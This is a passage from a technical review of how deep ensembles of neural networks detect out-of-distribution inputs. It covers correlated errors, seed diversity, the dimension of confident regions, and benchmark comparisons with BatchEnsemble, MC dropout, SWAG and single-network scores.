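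Even models from separate developers may not make independent mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models from different companies gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong on one benchmark. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors. These studies used test questions and familiar kinds of image, so they don't measure the floor for OOD inputs, but they make independence implausible, especially for networks that differ only in their seeds. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that highly correlated members give a narrow range of predictions even when their shared prediction is wrong, so users have to check by experiment whether the members differ on unfamiliar inputs.

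### Far from the data, the members vote

The ensemble's behaviour becomes especially simple at great distances from the data. As Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks, each member becomes certain of some class along almost every ray. Let $c_m$ be the class that member $m$ ends up choosing as the input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$. Its probability for class $k$ tends to 1 if $c_m = k$ and to 0 otherwise, so the average tends to the share of members that vote for the class:

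$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} \bar p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{\#\{m : c_m = k\}}{M}.$$

If three of five members predict A and two predict B, the averaged probability of A tends to 0.6. The entropy of the average tends to 0.673, and so does the mutual information, because each member's entropy tends to zero. If all five predict A, the ensemble becomes as certain as a single network and the mutual information tends to zero. The largest averaged probability tends to the fraction of members that predict the most common class, which for five members is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Far enough out, a 95% threshold therefore flags every input on which the members disagree.

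*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves a related result for inputs in which only one feature grows, such as a single measurement in a patient's record. Under mild conditions on the weights, each network again becomes certain of one class. For an ensemble, the paper proves that the maximum averaged probability, the variance between members, the entropy and the mutual information all converge to fixed values. The main condition is that every logit changes with the growing feature in the last linear region. This condition fails, for example, when a decision boundary is exactly parallel to that feature's axis.

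Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these scores cannot reliably identify OOD inputs, since uncertainty stops rising as an input moves further away. This conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports, because a score that settles at a high value still works as a warning. For example, the mutual information of a three-to-two split is near the maximum for two classes. The score fails when it settles at a low value, which happens when the vote is unanimous or nearly so. Ulmer and Cinà leave open how the final value depends on the differences between members, although their experiments suggest that it does.

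If the $M$ members voted independently and chose each of $K$ classes equally often, the probability of a unanimous vote would be $K \times K^{-M} = K^{1-M}$. For five members, this is one in 10,000 with ten classes but one in 16 with two, so an ensemble gives much less protection on two-class problems even in this ideal case. Real votes are not independent, and members whose decisions rest on the same few directions in the data may be unanimous far more often.

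Google PAIR's explainer illustrates the effect with points in a plane that an ensemble labels red or blue. A single model has a steep boundary, so its predictions are confident even close to the boundary. As the number of models increases, their boundaries diverge and the band of uncertain predictions widens, especially far from the training points. Models with bent boundaries produce more uncertainty than models with straight ones. Outside the band, all the models predict the same colour, so the average stays confident.

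### Why different seeds give different networks

Researchers often use the picture of a loss landscape to explain why ensemble members trained on the same data learn different functions. Each setting of the weights is a point in the landscape, and its height is the training loss. Training starts at a random point and moves downhill until it reaches a basin where the loss is low. A large network's landscape has many such basins.

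Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested whether networks in different basins also make different predictions. On CIFAR-10 they trained two small convolutional networks, with test accuracies of 64% and 71%, and a ResNet20, with 90%. They repeated some of the experiments on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each pair of networks, they measured the angle between the weight vectors and the share of test images that the two networks labeled differently.

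Networks saved at different times during one training run had similar weights and made similar predictions. Networks trained from different starting points had almost perpendicular weight vectors and disagreed on many more test images. The angle alone is weak evidence that the networks learned different functions, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weight vector without changing any prediction. The disagreement on test images is stronger evidence because it compares the functions directly.

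Distance between the networks' weights does not seem to explain the disagreement by itself. Fort and colleagues tested whether a single training run could yield an equally varied ensemble. They generated many networks around one trained solution by moving its weights in random directions, switching off random units (dropout), or drawing new weights from a normal distribution fitted to the last part of training. Some of these networks were far from the original in weight space, but their predictions remained close to the original's. At a given level of accuracy, none of the methods produced as much disagreement as training again from a new starting point.

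They also ran networks trained on CIFAR-10 on images of house numbers from SVHN. They measured disagreement within groups of five networks by summing the Kullback–Leibler divergences between each network's prediction and the average prediction.

| Source of the five networks | Disagreement on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Independent training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Different moments of one run | 0.153 |
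| Normal distribution, five main directions | 0.087 |
| Normal distribution, each weight varied separately | 0.034 |

Independent runs disagreed about two and a half times as much as snapshots of one run, which is direct evidence that new seeds make predictions on OOD images more varied. The disagreement is still well below the possible score of $5\ln 5 \approx 8.0$, which the paper's formula gives when five networks are each certain of a different class.

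Networks also disagree less on familiar test images than they would if their mistakes were unrelated. If two ten-class networks are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, exactly one of them is right on 18% of the images. Both are wrong on 1%, and they choose different wrong classes in eight ninths of those cases, so they disagree on about 18.9% of the images in total. Fort and colleagues calculated this upper limit on disagreement for their own networks and found that even independently trained ones stayed below it.

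Fort and colleagues varied the starting weights and the order of the training data separately. Both added some variety, but the starting weights had the larger effect. Even two runs with the same starting weights and data order ended with slightly different predictions on graphics processors, because this hardware does not repeat its arithmetic exactly. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that an extremely small change to the weights early in training reliably sends otherwise identical runs towards different minima. The same change has much less effect later, so the early part of training determines which minimum a run approaches.

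It is less clear that members need to be in separate basins. The loss rises steeply along a straight line between two trained networks, but curved paths with a low loss connect them. Fort and colleagues found that along such a path, accuracy stayed nearly constant while the predictions changed from one network's to the other's. A high loss barrier therefore doesn't explain why two networks differ. Still, *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) reports difficulty building an equally good ensemble inside one basin.

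Networks with nearly the same accuracy on familiar data can differ considerably as OOD detectors. Fang and colleagues trained five networks on ImageNet that differed only in their seeds, with accuracies from 74.25% to 74.46%. They measured the share of OOD images a detector wrongly accepted when its threshold accepted 95% of familiar images. With RankFeat, a detector that first removes the strongest component of a network's features, this error ranged from 46.58% to 84.70%. It varied much less with the ordinary maximum probability, ranging from 55.7% to 61.0% on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. The seed matters for both detectors, but the wide range mostly reflects RankFeat's sensitivity to it. Even when their error rates are similar, the five networks may accept different images.

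### Measuring the region with random slices

The intersection bound suggests that an ensemble's confident regions should be smaller than a single network's, but it doesn't give their size. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk, Ganguli and Schoenholz, 2022) measures these regions in trained networks, including ensembles, by their codimension, the number of dimensions that a set lacks compared with the space around it.

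In three-dimensional space, a plane has two dimensions and codimension 1, while a line has one dimension and codimension 2. Two planes at an angle meet in a line, so their codimensions add to give 1 + 1 = 2. A plane and a line usually meet in a point, which has codimension 1 + 2 = 3. Two lines usually miss each other, because 2 + 2 is more than the three dimensions available. When sets do meet, the sum is only an upper limit on the codimension of their intersection. For example, two planes that coincide meet in the whole plane, which has codimension 1.

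This rule also gives a way to measure the dimension of an unknown set. A random slice with $d$ dimensions generally meets a flat set with $n$ dimensions if $d + n$ is at least $D$, the dimension of the whole space. The smallest $d$ that reliably hits the set is therefore its codimension, $D - n$. In three dimensions, for example, this is one for a plane, which a random line generally hits, and two for a line, which takes a random plane to hit.

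A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues measured the high-confidence region for a class as follows.

1. Choose a random training image $X_0$ from a different class.
2. Draw $d$ random perpendicular directions. Together with $X_0$, they define a slice of the input space.
3. Starting at $X_0$, use gradient descent to find a point in the slice to which the network gives the target class as high a probability as possible.
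4. Repeat this ten times for each value of $d$, with new images and directions.
5. Fit a curve to the probabilities and find the value $d^*$ at which it crosses 50%. The region's effective dimension is $3072 - d^*$.

Optimisation is essential here. Random sampling would almost never find a confident point in so large a space, even if a slice contained one.

Strictly speaking, a region in which the probability exceeds 50% has all 3,072 dimensions, because any sufficiently small change to an image inside it leaves the image inside. In the same sense a sheet of paper has three dimensions, although for many purposes it behaves like part of a plane. The slicing method measures something closer to this practical notion. Project the region onto a sphere of radius 1 around $X_0$, call the result $S$, and let $g$ be a vector of $D$ independent standard normal numbers. The effective dimension is

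$$d_{\text{eff}} = w(S)^2, \qquad w(S) = \mathbb{E}_g\Big[\max_{x\in S}\, g\cdot x\Big],$$

where the positions $x$ are relative to $X_0$. The quantity $w(S)$, called the Gaussian width, is large if $S$ extends far in many directions. For a flat set with $n$ dimensions, the formula gives approximately $n$. A result known as Gordon's escape theorem says that a random slice with $d$ dimensions probably misses $S$ if $w(S)^2$ is well below $D - d$, which matches the rule for flat sets.

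Under this definition, a lower effective dimension can mean that a region is flatter, smaller or further from $X_0$. For example, a ball that shrinks or moves away from $X_0$ covers less of the sphere, so its effective dimension falls even though its shape stays the same.

For a single ResNet20 with an accuracy above 90%, the confident regions of all ten classes had more than 3,000 effective dimensions, so changing a picture of a truck along fewer than 72 random directions was typically enough to make the network classify it as, for example, a cat. The photographs of any one class had an effective dimension of only about 4.5. Two networks trained from different seeds gave similar values of $d^*$, but their confident regions need not lie in the same place even when they have the same dimension.

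Ensembling was the only technique in the study that improved performance while lowering the dimension of the confident regions. Most other changes that improved a network, including wider layers, more training data and data augmentation, raised that dimension. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues averaged the probabilities of several ResNet20 networks, each trained for 50 epochs, and repeated the search. For all ten classes, larger ensembles required slices with more dimensions to reach a confident region.

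For small ensembles, the codimension was roughly proportional to the number of members. For example, if one network's region had a codimension of 30, the region of a three-member ensemble would have a codimension of about 90 and an effective dimension of 2,982. This would be expected if the members' regions were oriented at random and the ensemble's region were their intersection. Consistent with this, plots of a two-dimensional slice showed that single networks had long streaks of high probability running in different directions, and that these streaks disappeared from the average. If all members had the same confident regions, the codimension would not have grown.

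The intersection bound does not explain this result by itself, because the average can exceed the study's 50% threshold without every member being confident. With two members, one could give the class a probability of 1 and the other only 0.01. In a large ensemble, it could be enough for a little over half of the members to be confident. The study still found that codimensions roughly add in small ensembles of one architecture on one dataset. This rule did not fit larger ensembles as well, perhaps partly because not every member has to be confident.

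The points in these regions are also very different from the inputs an OOD detector usually receives, because an optimiser searched for them. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) generated such points by adjusting random noise, keeping the pixels within the valid range, until a network was more than 90% confident of a chosen class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images looked like noise and varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real images of a class by the same measure.

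The dimension of a network's high-confidence regions is not always a sign of how good the network is. Salvatore and colleagues, who did not test ensembles, found lower-dimensional regions in networks that resist adversarial examples. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues had earlier found higher-dimensional regions in networks that cope better with noise and other ordinary image corruptions. The two studies measured dimension differently and tested different kinds of robustness, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

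For natural OOD images, the position of the confident region matters more than its size, because photographs occupy a tiny part of pixel space and vary mainly in relatively few directions. An ensemble's region could lose a hundred of its 3,000 dimensions and still contain most photographs of house numbers, or it could lose very few and exclude nearly all of them. Whether averaging lowers the confidence on those photographs depends on whether the members disagree about them.

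## How well do deep ensembles detect out-of-distribution inputs?

On image benchmarks, a deep ensemble usually separates OOD inputs from familiar ones better than a single network of the same kind, typically by one to four points of AUROC. Most of the gain comes from the first few members. Architecture and training settings can affect detection as much as ensembling does, and some single-network detectors outperform ensembles on particular datasets.

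### Early tests

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits and tested them on NotMNIST, a set of images of the letters A to J in many fonts. The entropy of the average prediction on the letters rose as they added networks to the ensemble. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, which runs one network several times with random units switched off and averages the results, still gave some letters an entropy close to zero. They also tested both methods on a mix of digits and letters, counting any label for a letter as an error. The ensemble made fewer errors than MC dropout among high-confidence predictions.

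In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues ran a much broader comparison that included images, text and advertising clicks. They gradually changed the test data, for example by blurring images or adding noise, and checked whether each method's confidence still matched its accuracy. Every method got worse as the changes became stronger, but deep ensembles performed best on most measures. Ensembles with about five members gave most of the benefit.

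Averaging reduces overconfidence on such data but doesn't eliminate it. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) followed the same protocol with smaller ensembles. On the most heavily corrupted version of CIFAR-10, a single network had an accuracy of 55.8% and an average gap of 32.3 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. Averaging the predictions of four networks raised accuracy to 57.5% and reduced the gap to 20.6 points.

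### Four networks compared with one

Zamyatin and colleagues also tested OOD detection, training on CIFAR-10 and using SVHN house numbers as the OOD data. They used a ResNet-18 throughout and scored each image by its maximum averaged probability. Besides MC dropout, they included BatchEnsemble, which puts several members inside one network to save memory. The third column of results gives the percentage of SVHN images that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

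| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC | SVHN images accepted | Mutual information on SVHN | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 89.3% | 31.8% | – | 11.2 million |
| MC dropout, four passes | 93.6% | 88.4% | 32.4% | 0.122 | 11.2 million |
| BatchEnsemble, four members | 93.8% | 88.8% | 29.7% | 0.010 | 11.2 million |
| Deep ensemble, four members | 95.2% | 92.4% | 19.9% | 0.277 | 44.7 million |

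Only the deep ensemble clearly improved on the single network. The results are averages over five repetitions. The 95% confidence intervals for the two AUROCs overlap slightly, but those for the share of accepted images do not, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to the choice of random seeds.

MC dropout's predictions disagreed considerably on SVHN, as measured by mutual information, but its AUROC was no better than the single network's. Disagreement between predictions therefore doesn't guarantee better detection, at least when inputs are scored by averaged confidence.

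### Why BatchEnsemble behaves like one network

In each layer, BatchEnsemble's members share a weight matrix $W$. Member $i$ has two vectors of its own, $r_i$ and $s_i$, which rescale the rows and columns of that matrix:

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^{\top}$$

The symbol $\circ$ means multiplication entry by entry. Applying $W_i$ to an input is the same as rescaling the input by $s_i$, multiplying by the shared matrix, and rescaling the output by $r_i$. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights, and four members add only 4,096 scale factors. Four independent networks would need 1,048,576 weights for the same layer.

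These savings severely restrict how the members can differ. Dividing one member's weights by another's, entry by entry, gives

$$\frac{(W_1)_{ab}}{(W_2)_{ab}} = \frac{r_{1,a}}{r_{2,a}} \cdot \frac{s_{1,b}}{s_{2,b}},$$

so the ratios in every row follow the same pattern. If the first row has ratios of 2 and 3, the second can have 4 and 6, but not 5 and 1. Independently trained networks have no such restriction. Zamyatin and colleagues prove that the weights available to BatchEnsemble form a vanishingly small part of those available to a deep ensemble.

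BatchEnsemble's members could in principle still make different predictions, because a scale factor near zero effectively switches off a unit, which would let members rely on different parts of the shared network. Zamyatin and colleagues tested this by training four-member ensembles of small networks on MNIST. BatchEnsemble's members almost always chose the same class, whether the images were ordinary digits, corrupted digits or Fashion-MNIST clothing. Members of a deep ensemble disagreed substantially.

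The weights of BatchEnsemble's members were also nearly identical, with a cosine similarity close to 1. Training apparently made them more similar, because the scale factors began as random numbers with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which implies an initial cosine similarity of about $(1/1.25)^2 = 0.64$.

A more flexible version, which rescales the individual weights inside each convolution, reached an AUROC of 91.1% on SVHN. Its accuracy fell to 93.1%, and its mutual information on SVHN was only 0.043. Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that each member was less certain on its own.

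BatchEnsemble may do better in other settings. Its inventors reported stronger results with wider and deeper networks, which they trained for 250 to 375 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 75. Zamyatin and colleagues think much of that advantage came from the larger networks. BatchEnsemble saved little training time in their comparison because they trained every member on every image. Training took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble and 15 for a single network.

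### How many members are worth training?

*Efficient Credal Prediction Through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) compared ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 ResNet-18 networks, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on five OOD datasets. One of its methods trains an ordinary deep ensemble but, instead of averaging the members' predictions, records the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class. All the distributions that fit within these limits form a credal set, and the uncertainty score is the difference between the largest and smallest entropy in that set.

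Going from 5 to 10 members raised the AUROC by 0.8 points on average over the five datasets. Going from 10 to 20 raised it by another 0.4 points, half the gain for twice as many extra networks. On SVHN, for example, the AUROC rose from 94.3% to 95.3% and then to 95.7%. These figures may not apply exactly to averaged confidence, because the range between the lowest and highest probabilities can only widen as the ensemble grows.

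A large ensemble of less accurate networks can detect out-of-distribution inputs worse than a small ensemble of more accurate ones. Hofman and colleagues also tested ensembles of Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over their weights instead of a single value for each. Each Bayesian network had an accuracy of about 87%, compared with 94% for the ordinary ones. An ensemble of twenty Bayesian networks had an AUROC of 90.7% on SVHN, compared with 94.3% for an ensemble of five ordinary networks.

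A less drastic way to combine the two ideas is to train an ordinary ensemble and add uncertainty about the weights afterwards. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen et al., 2025) tests this on images, text and molecules, with ensembles of up to 20 networks drawn from 30 trained for each task. One of the methods it tests, SWAG, trains each network further and fits a normal distribution to the weights recorded during this extra training. Each ensemble member then contributes the average prediction of several networks sampled from its distribution.

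The CIFAR-100 results show how the benefit changes with ensemble size. The table gives the average log probability of the correct class, where higher is better, and the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. All the numbers are for familiar test images.

| Members | Log probability, ordinary | Log probability, SWAG | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, SWAG |
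|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.022 | −0.960 | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| 2 | −0.885 | −0.863 | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 5 | −0.799 | −0.802 | 3.4% | 6.3% |
| 10 | −0.770 | −0.782 | 4.4% | 7.3% |
| 20 | −0.755 | −0.772 | 4.9% | 7.9% |

SWAG helps one or two networks, makes almost no difference with five, and slightly hurts with ten or more. This may be because the larger SWAG ensembles are underconfident. The calibration errors show that a single ordinary network is overconfident and that averaging two nearly corrects this. Adding more networks probably lowers confidence too much, and SWAG ensembles reach that point with fewer networks because SWAG lowers each network's confidence before averaging. Jordahn and colleagues cite earlier work which found that an ensemble of well-calibrated networks can be underconfident.

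For OOD detection, the Bayesian ensembles kept a very small lead even with 10 or 20 members, and which Bayesian method did best depended on the dataset and architecture. SWAG also needs far more memory, storing about a hundred times as many numbers per member as an ordinary network in most of these experiments. Some Bayesian treatment is worthwhile when there is room for only one or two networks, and Jordahn and colleagues recommend a less demanding version that covers only the last layer. Otherwise, they recommend a larger ordinary ensemble.

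### Luck, training and network size

Out-of-distribution detection depends heavily on the random seed on CIFAR-10, as Fang and colleagues also found on ImageNet, and averaging reduces this dependence. They trained ten Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, using the maximum probability as the score. At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, a single network wrongly accepted 44.8% of the house numbers on average, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. The best network accepted 30.1% and the worst 60.2%, although their accuracies on CIFAR-10 were almost equal, at 94.30% and 94.12% respectively.

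The average error fell to 33.7% with two networks and was 34.0% with eight (standard deviation 2.5 points), so nearly all the improvement came from the second network. The best single network did better than the average eight-member ensemble, but nobody could have identified it without OOD examples. The spread for eight members is small partly because Fang and colleagues drew three groups of eight from the same ten networks, so any two groups share at least six. They also averaged logits, which may affect the result.

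Training settings can matter as much as ensembling. Fang and colleagues and Zamyatin and colleagues both tested a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, using the maximum probability. Fang and colleagues' single networks had an average AUROC of 86.5%, which rose to 89.2% with eight members. Zamyatin and colleagues' single networks averaged 89.3%. Zamyatin and colleagues trained for half as many epochs and used a penalty on large weights that was five times as strong, among other differences. The single networks differed far more in the share of images they wrongly accepted, 71.7% against 31.8%, but not all software packages calculate this share the same way, so the AUROCs are the safer comparison.

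Comparisons within one software framework avoid some of these problems. Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) released *Torch-Uncertainty*, a library that trains and evaluates deep ensembles, BatchEnsemble, MC dropout and many other methods with common routines. Zamyatin and colleagues used its default settings. Researchers still have to choose which training epoch to evaluate, and Lafage and colleagues show that the best epoch on one measure can be a poor choice for another.

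A single larger network sometimes detects OOD inputs better than an ensemble with more parameters. In Fang and colleagues' tests, an ensemble of eight ResNet-18 networks accepted 66.7% of SVHN images as in-distribution, while one Wide ResNet with fewer than half as many parameters in total accepted 44.8%. On Places365, a set of scene photographs, the ensemble did slightly better, accepting 57.9% compared with the Wide ResNet's 59.8%. On ImageNet, they compared three DenseNets with one ResNet-50 that had about as many parameters as the three combined. Using the maximum probability, the DenseNet ensemble accepted fewer OOD images in all four test sets, by two to five percentage points.

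In the ImageNet experiments, going from one DenseNet to four reduced the share of wrongly accepted iNaturalist images from 58.4% to 53.4%. The four-member ensemble accepted between 63% and 71% of the images in the other three OOD datasets, so it still missed most of the unfamiliar images in all four.

The benefit also depends on what one averages. Some detectors measure how close an image's representation is to those of the training images. Fang and colleagues averaged the representations of several networks before applying such detectors, with uneven results. For ResNet-18 networks on SVHN, a detector based on the distance to each class's average representation accepted 24.7% of OOD images with one network but only 3.8% with eight. On LSUN, another set of scene photographs, the share accepted by a nearest-neighbour detector rose from 40.1% to 57.4%. Separately trained networks need not use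 the same unit for the same feature, so averaging their activations can mix unrelated features. Averaging class probabilities avoids this problem because each output stands for the same class in every network.

### Easy and difficult OOD data

House numbers and pictures of clothes look very different from the photographs in CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 is a harder test because its photographs have the same size and style but show different classes. Hofman and colleagues tested both kinds of OOD data and compared ensembles with methods that need only one network. They reported AUROCs for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and used the entropy range as the ensembles' OOD score.

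| Method | Networks | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | Places365 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decalibration | 1 | 89.4% | 93.3% | 88.6% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Evidential deep learning | 1 | 93.8% | 94.0% | 88.9% | 88.7% | 86.6% |
| Feature density | 1 | 97.3% | 89.2% | 96.9% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 90.4% | 90.5% | 87.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 20 | 95.7% | 95.2% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 89.0% |

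Decalibration is Hofman and colleagues' own method, shown here at its best setting. It shifts the logits of a trained network and records how far each class probability can move before the network fits its training data too poorly. Evidential deep learning uses a special loss to train a network to output an amount of evidence for each class, and treats a small total as a sign of uncertainty. The feature density method resembles the density score of Pearce and colleagues.

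The 20-member ensemble had the highest AUROC on CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST. On the other three datasets, the density of a single network's representations scored higher than the ensemble, by almost eight points on ImageNet. Evidential deep learning scored close to the five-member ensemble on SVHN and slightly above it on Fashion-MNIST. Hofman and colleagues conclude that no method is best overall.

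The density score reached 96.9% on ImageNet but only 87.3% on CIFAR-100, although both contain photographs of everyday objects. Image processing may explain the gap. ImageNet and Places365 photographs are much larger than CIFAR-10's, and shrinking them can leave traces that a density score may detect. CIFAR-100 images come from the same original collection as CIFAR-10 and are the same size. If this explanation is right, the density score would lose part of its advantage on unfamiliar photographs processed the same way as the training data.

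ImageNet also contains many images of dogs, ships and trucks, which are CIFAR-10 classes. An ensemble that confidently recognises a dog in one of these images is classifying it correctly, but its confidence lowers its detection score. The ensemble's 89.0% may therefore understate how well it detects unfamiliar objects. Li and colleagues describe this mismatch between uncertainty about an image's class and the image's source.

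Ensembles need a lot of computation to achieve their accuracy on the harder data. Training ten networks took Hofman and colleagues almost six hours, compared with 36 minutes for one. Evaluating the ten networks took 11.4 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for decalibration.

### Regression

In regression, a network predicts a number instead of a class. Each member of a deep ensemble usually predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and the variance of the combined prediction is

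$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m - \mu_*)^2,$$

where $\mu_*$ is the average of the means. The second term measures disagreement. One can use the total variance to rank inputs by uncertainty, or turn it into an interval that should contain the true value a certain share of the time.

Such intervals can be far too narrow. In the crash simulations of *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 42% of the time on average. The ensemble could still have a high AUROC if its intervals were widest on unfamiliar designs, but an engineer would have to set the alarm threshold from measured errors rather than the nominal 95%.

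Adding members does not necessarily improve calibration in regression either. When Jordahn and colleagues predicted the energies of molecules, going from one network to 20 reduced the average error by 38%, but the calibration error rose from 0.051 to 0.134. The ensemble may have been underconfident, the opposite of the problem in the crash simulations. If each member's variance matches its own error, and averaging makes the prediction more accurate, the combined variance is too large.

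Jordahn and colleagues also tested these ensembles on molecules from another dataset. Ensembles whose members used SWAG detected these molecules better than ordinary ensembles did, but the best results came from using only the average of the weights that SWAG collects for each member, with no distribution around it. In this case, at least, the improvement seems to have come from better individual networks rather than from the added uncertainty about their weights.

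## Is it disagreement between members that reveals unfamiliar inputs?

In experiments on image classifiers, ensemble members disagree more on unfamiliar images, but mainly because each member is less certain about them. Disagreement by itself is not a good detector of OOD inputs, and a single network can do the same job as an ensemble. Disagreement adds most to detection when the members are individually confident. These results suggest that the usual explanation of why ensembles detect OOD inputs is incomplete. It holds that training constrains the members' predictions only on familiar inputs, so they agree there and disagree elsewhere.

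### Disagreement at a fixed level of uncertainty

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, separated the two effects with a quadratic measure of uncertainty, $U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which is zero when one class has all the probability. For an ensemble, it splits exactly into two parts:

$$U(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} U\big(p^{(m)}\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{Var}_m\big[p_k^{(m)}\big]$$

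The first part is the members' average uncertainty and the second is their disagreement. If three members give class A a probability of 0.99 and two give it 0.01, the total uncertainty is 0.481, of which disagreement contributes 0.461.

If unfamiliarity itself causes disagreement, the variance should be higher on an OOD image than on a familiar image that makes the members equally uncertain. Abe and colleagues tested this with ensembles of ten architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Overall, the variance was higher on the OOD data because it contained more images that made individual networks uncertain. When they compared OOD and familiar images with the same average uncertainty, the variance was nearly identical, with differences that were either a few percentage points or not significant.

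This has a direct consequence for detection. Let $u$ be the average uncertainty and $v$ the disagreement. The best score that a detector can compute from these two numbers is the ratio of their probabilities under the two sources. If $v$ has the same distribution at each value of $u$, it cancels:

$$\frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(u)\,p_{\text{OOD}}(v \mid u)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(u)\,p_{\text{familiar}}(v \mid u)} = \frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(u)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(u)}$$

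Adding $v$ to a detector that already uses $u$ would then not improve it. This doesn't have to be true of every method. Abe and colleagues also ran exact Bayesian inference on a problem simple enough to allow it, and the variance was higher on OOD inputs even after they controlled for noise in the data. They therefore advise caution in interpreting a deep ensemble's disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

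However, their OOD images showed the same classes as the training data. Some came from repeating the original collection procedure, some from another source, and some from blurring or otherwise corrupting familiar images. A cat photographed in a slightly different style is a much milder test than an object from a class absent from the training data.

### Unseen classes at ImageNet scale

In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine OOD datasets, including other ImageNet classes, plants and animals, textures, medical images and noise. The table gives AUROCs for several scores. The energy score is $-\log\sum_k \exp(v_k)$, where $v_k$ are the logits, so it is high when all the logits are low.

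| Score | Mean of nine datasets | Similar ImageNet classes | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, entropy | 86.0% | 78.2% | 89.6% |
| Single network, energy | 88.6% | 76.0% | 90.8% |
| Ensemble, entropy of the average | 88.2% | 79.7% | 91.1% |
| Ensemble, average of the entropies | 88.1% | 79.8% | 91.7% |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 83.5% | 77.9% | 82.0% |
| Ensemble, average of the energies | 90.2% | 77.6% | 92.4% |

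Mutual information, the part of the ensemble's entropy that comes from disagreement between members, was worse at detecting OOD images than the entropy of a single network. The average of the members' entropies does not include disagreement, yet it did about as well as the entropy of the averaged prediction. Among images with the same average entropy, mutual information was again similar for familiar and OOD images, though slightly higher for textures.

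Mutual information does badly here because the members' own uncertainty does well. The entropy of the average cannot exceed $\log K$ for $K$ classes, which limits the room for disagreement:

$$I \le \log K - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)$$

Suppose there are two classes and every member gives one of them a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3. Each member's entropy is 0.611, so the mutual information can be at most 0.082, even if the members favour different classes. The limit is higher with 200 classes, but uncertain members still tend to produce low mutual information, since members have to be confident to contradict each other strongly. Many OOD images made all five networks uncertain and so had low mutual information.

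The exception, ImageNet-O, supports this explanation. Its creators selected these unfamiliar photographs because a trained ResNet classified them with high confidence. On these images, mutual information was the best of the scores that Xia and Bouganis compared.

Ensemble size also limits mutual information, which cannot exceed $\log M$ for $M$ members, or 1.61 for five. *Position* (2026) argues that this saturation makes mutual information unreliable for OOD detection. The limit seems too high to explain most of the results so far. The four-member ensemble that Zamyatin and colleagues tested on house numbers had an average mutual information of 0.277, out of a possible 1.39.

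### Averaging detectors

An ensemble detects OOD images better than one network, even though disagreement between its members is a poor signal. To explain this, Xia and Bouganis propose that each member is itself a detector, and that averaging helps because the detectors make different errors. Suppose one member gives an OOD photograph an entropy of 0.9 and a familiar one 0.2, while another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The second member wrongly gives the familiar photograph the higher entropy, but the averages, 0.65 for the OOD photograph and 0.40 for the familiar one, are in the correct order.

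This account still requires members to differ, because averaging five identical detectors would change nothing. But the differences help by cancelling errors, and their size on a particular image need not indicate whether the image is unfamiliar. If the account is right, averaging should also improve other scores. It did for energy, whose mean AUROC rose from 88.6% to 90.2%. For ImageNet classes similar to the training classes, however, entropy remained the better choice.

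### Can a larger network do the same?

For the Brier score, the variance term on any input equals the members' average score minus the ensemble's, so it measures how much averaging improves on a typical member. Abe and colleagues asked whether a larger network would bring the same improvement on the same images. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single, wider network, WideResNet-18-4. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set with the same classes.

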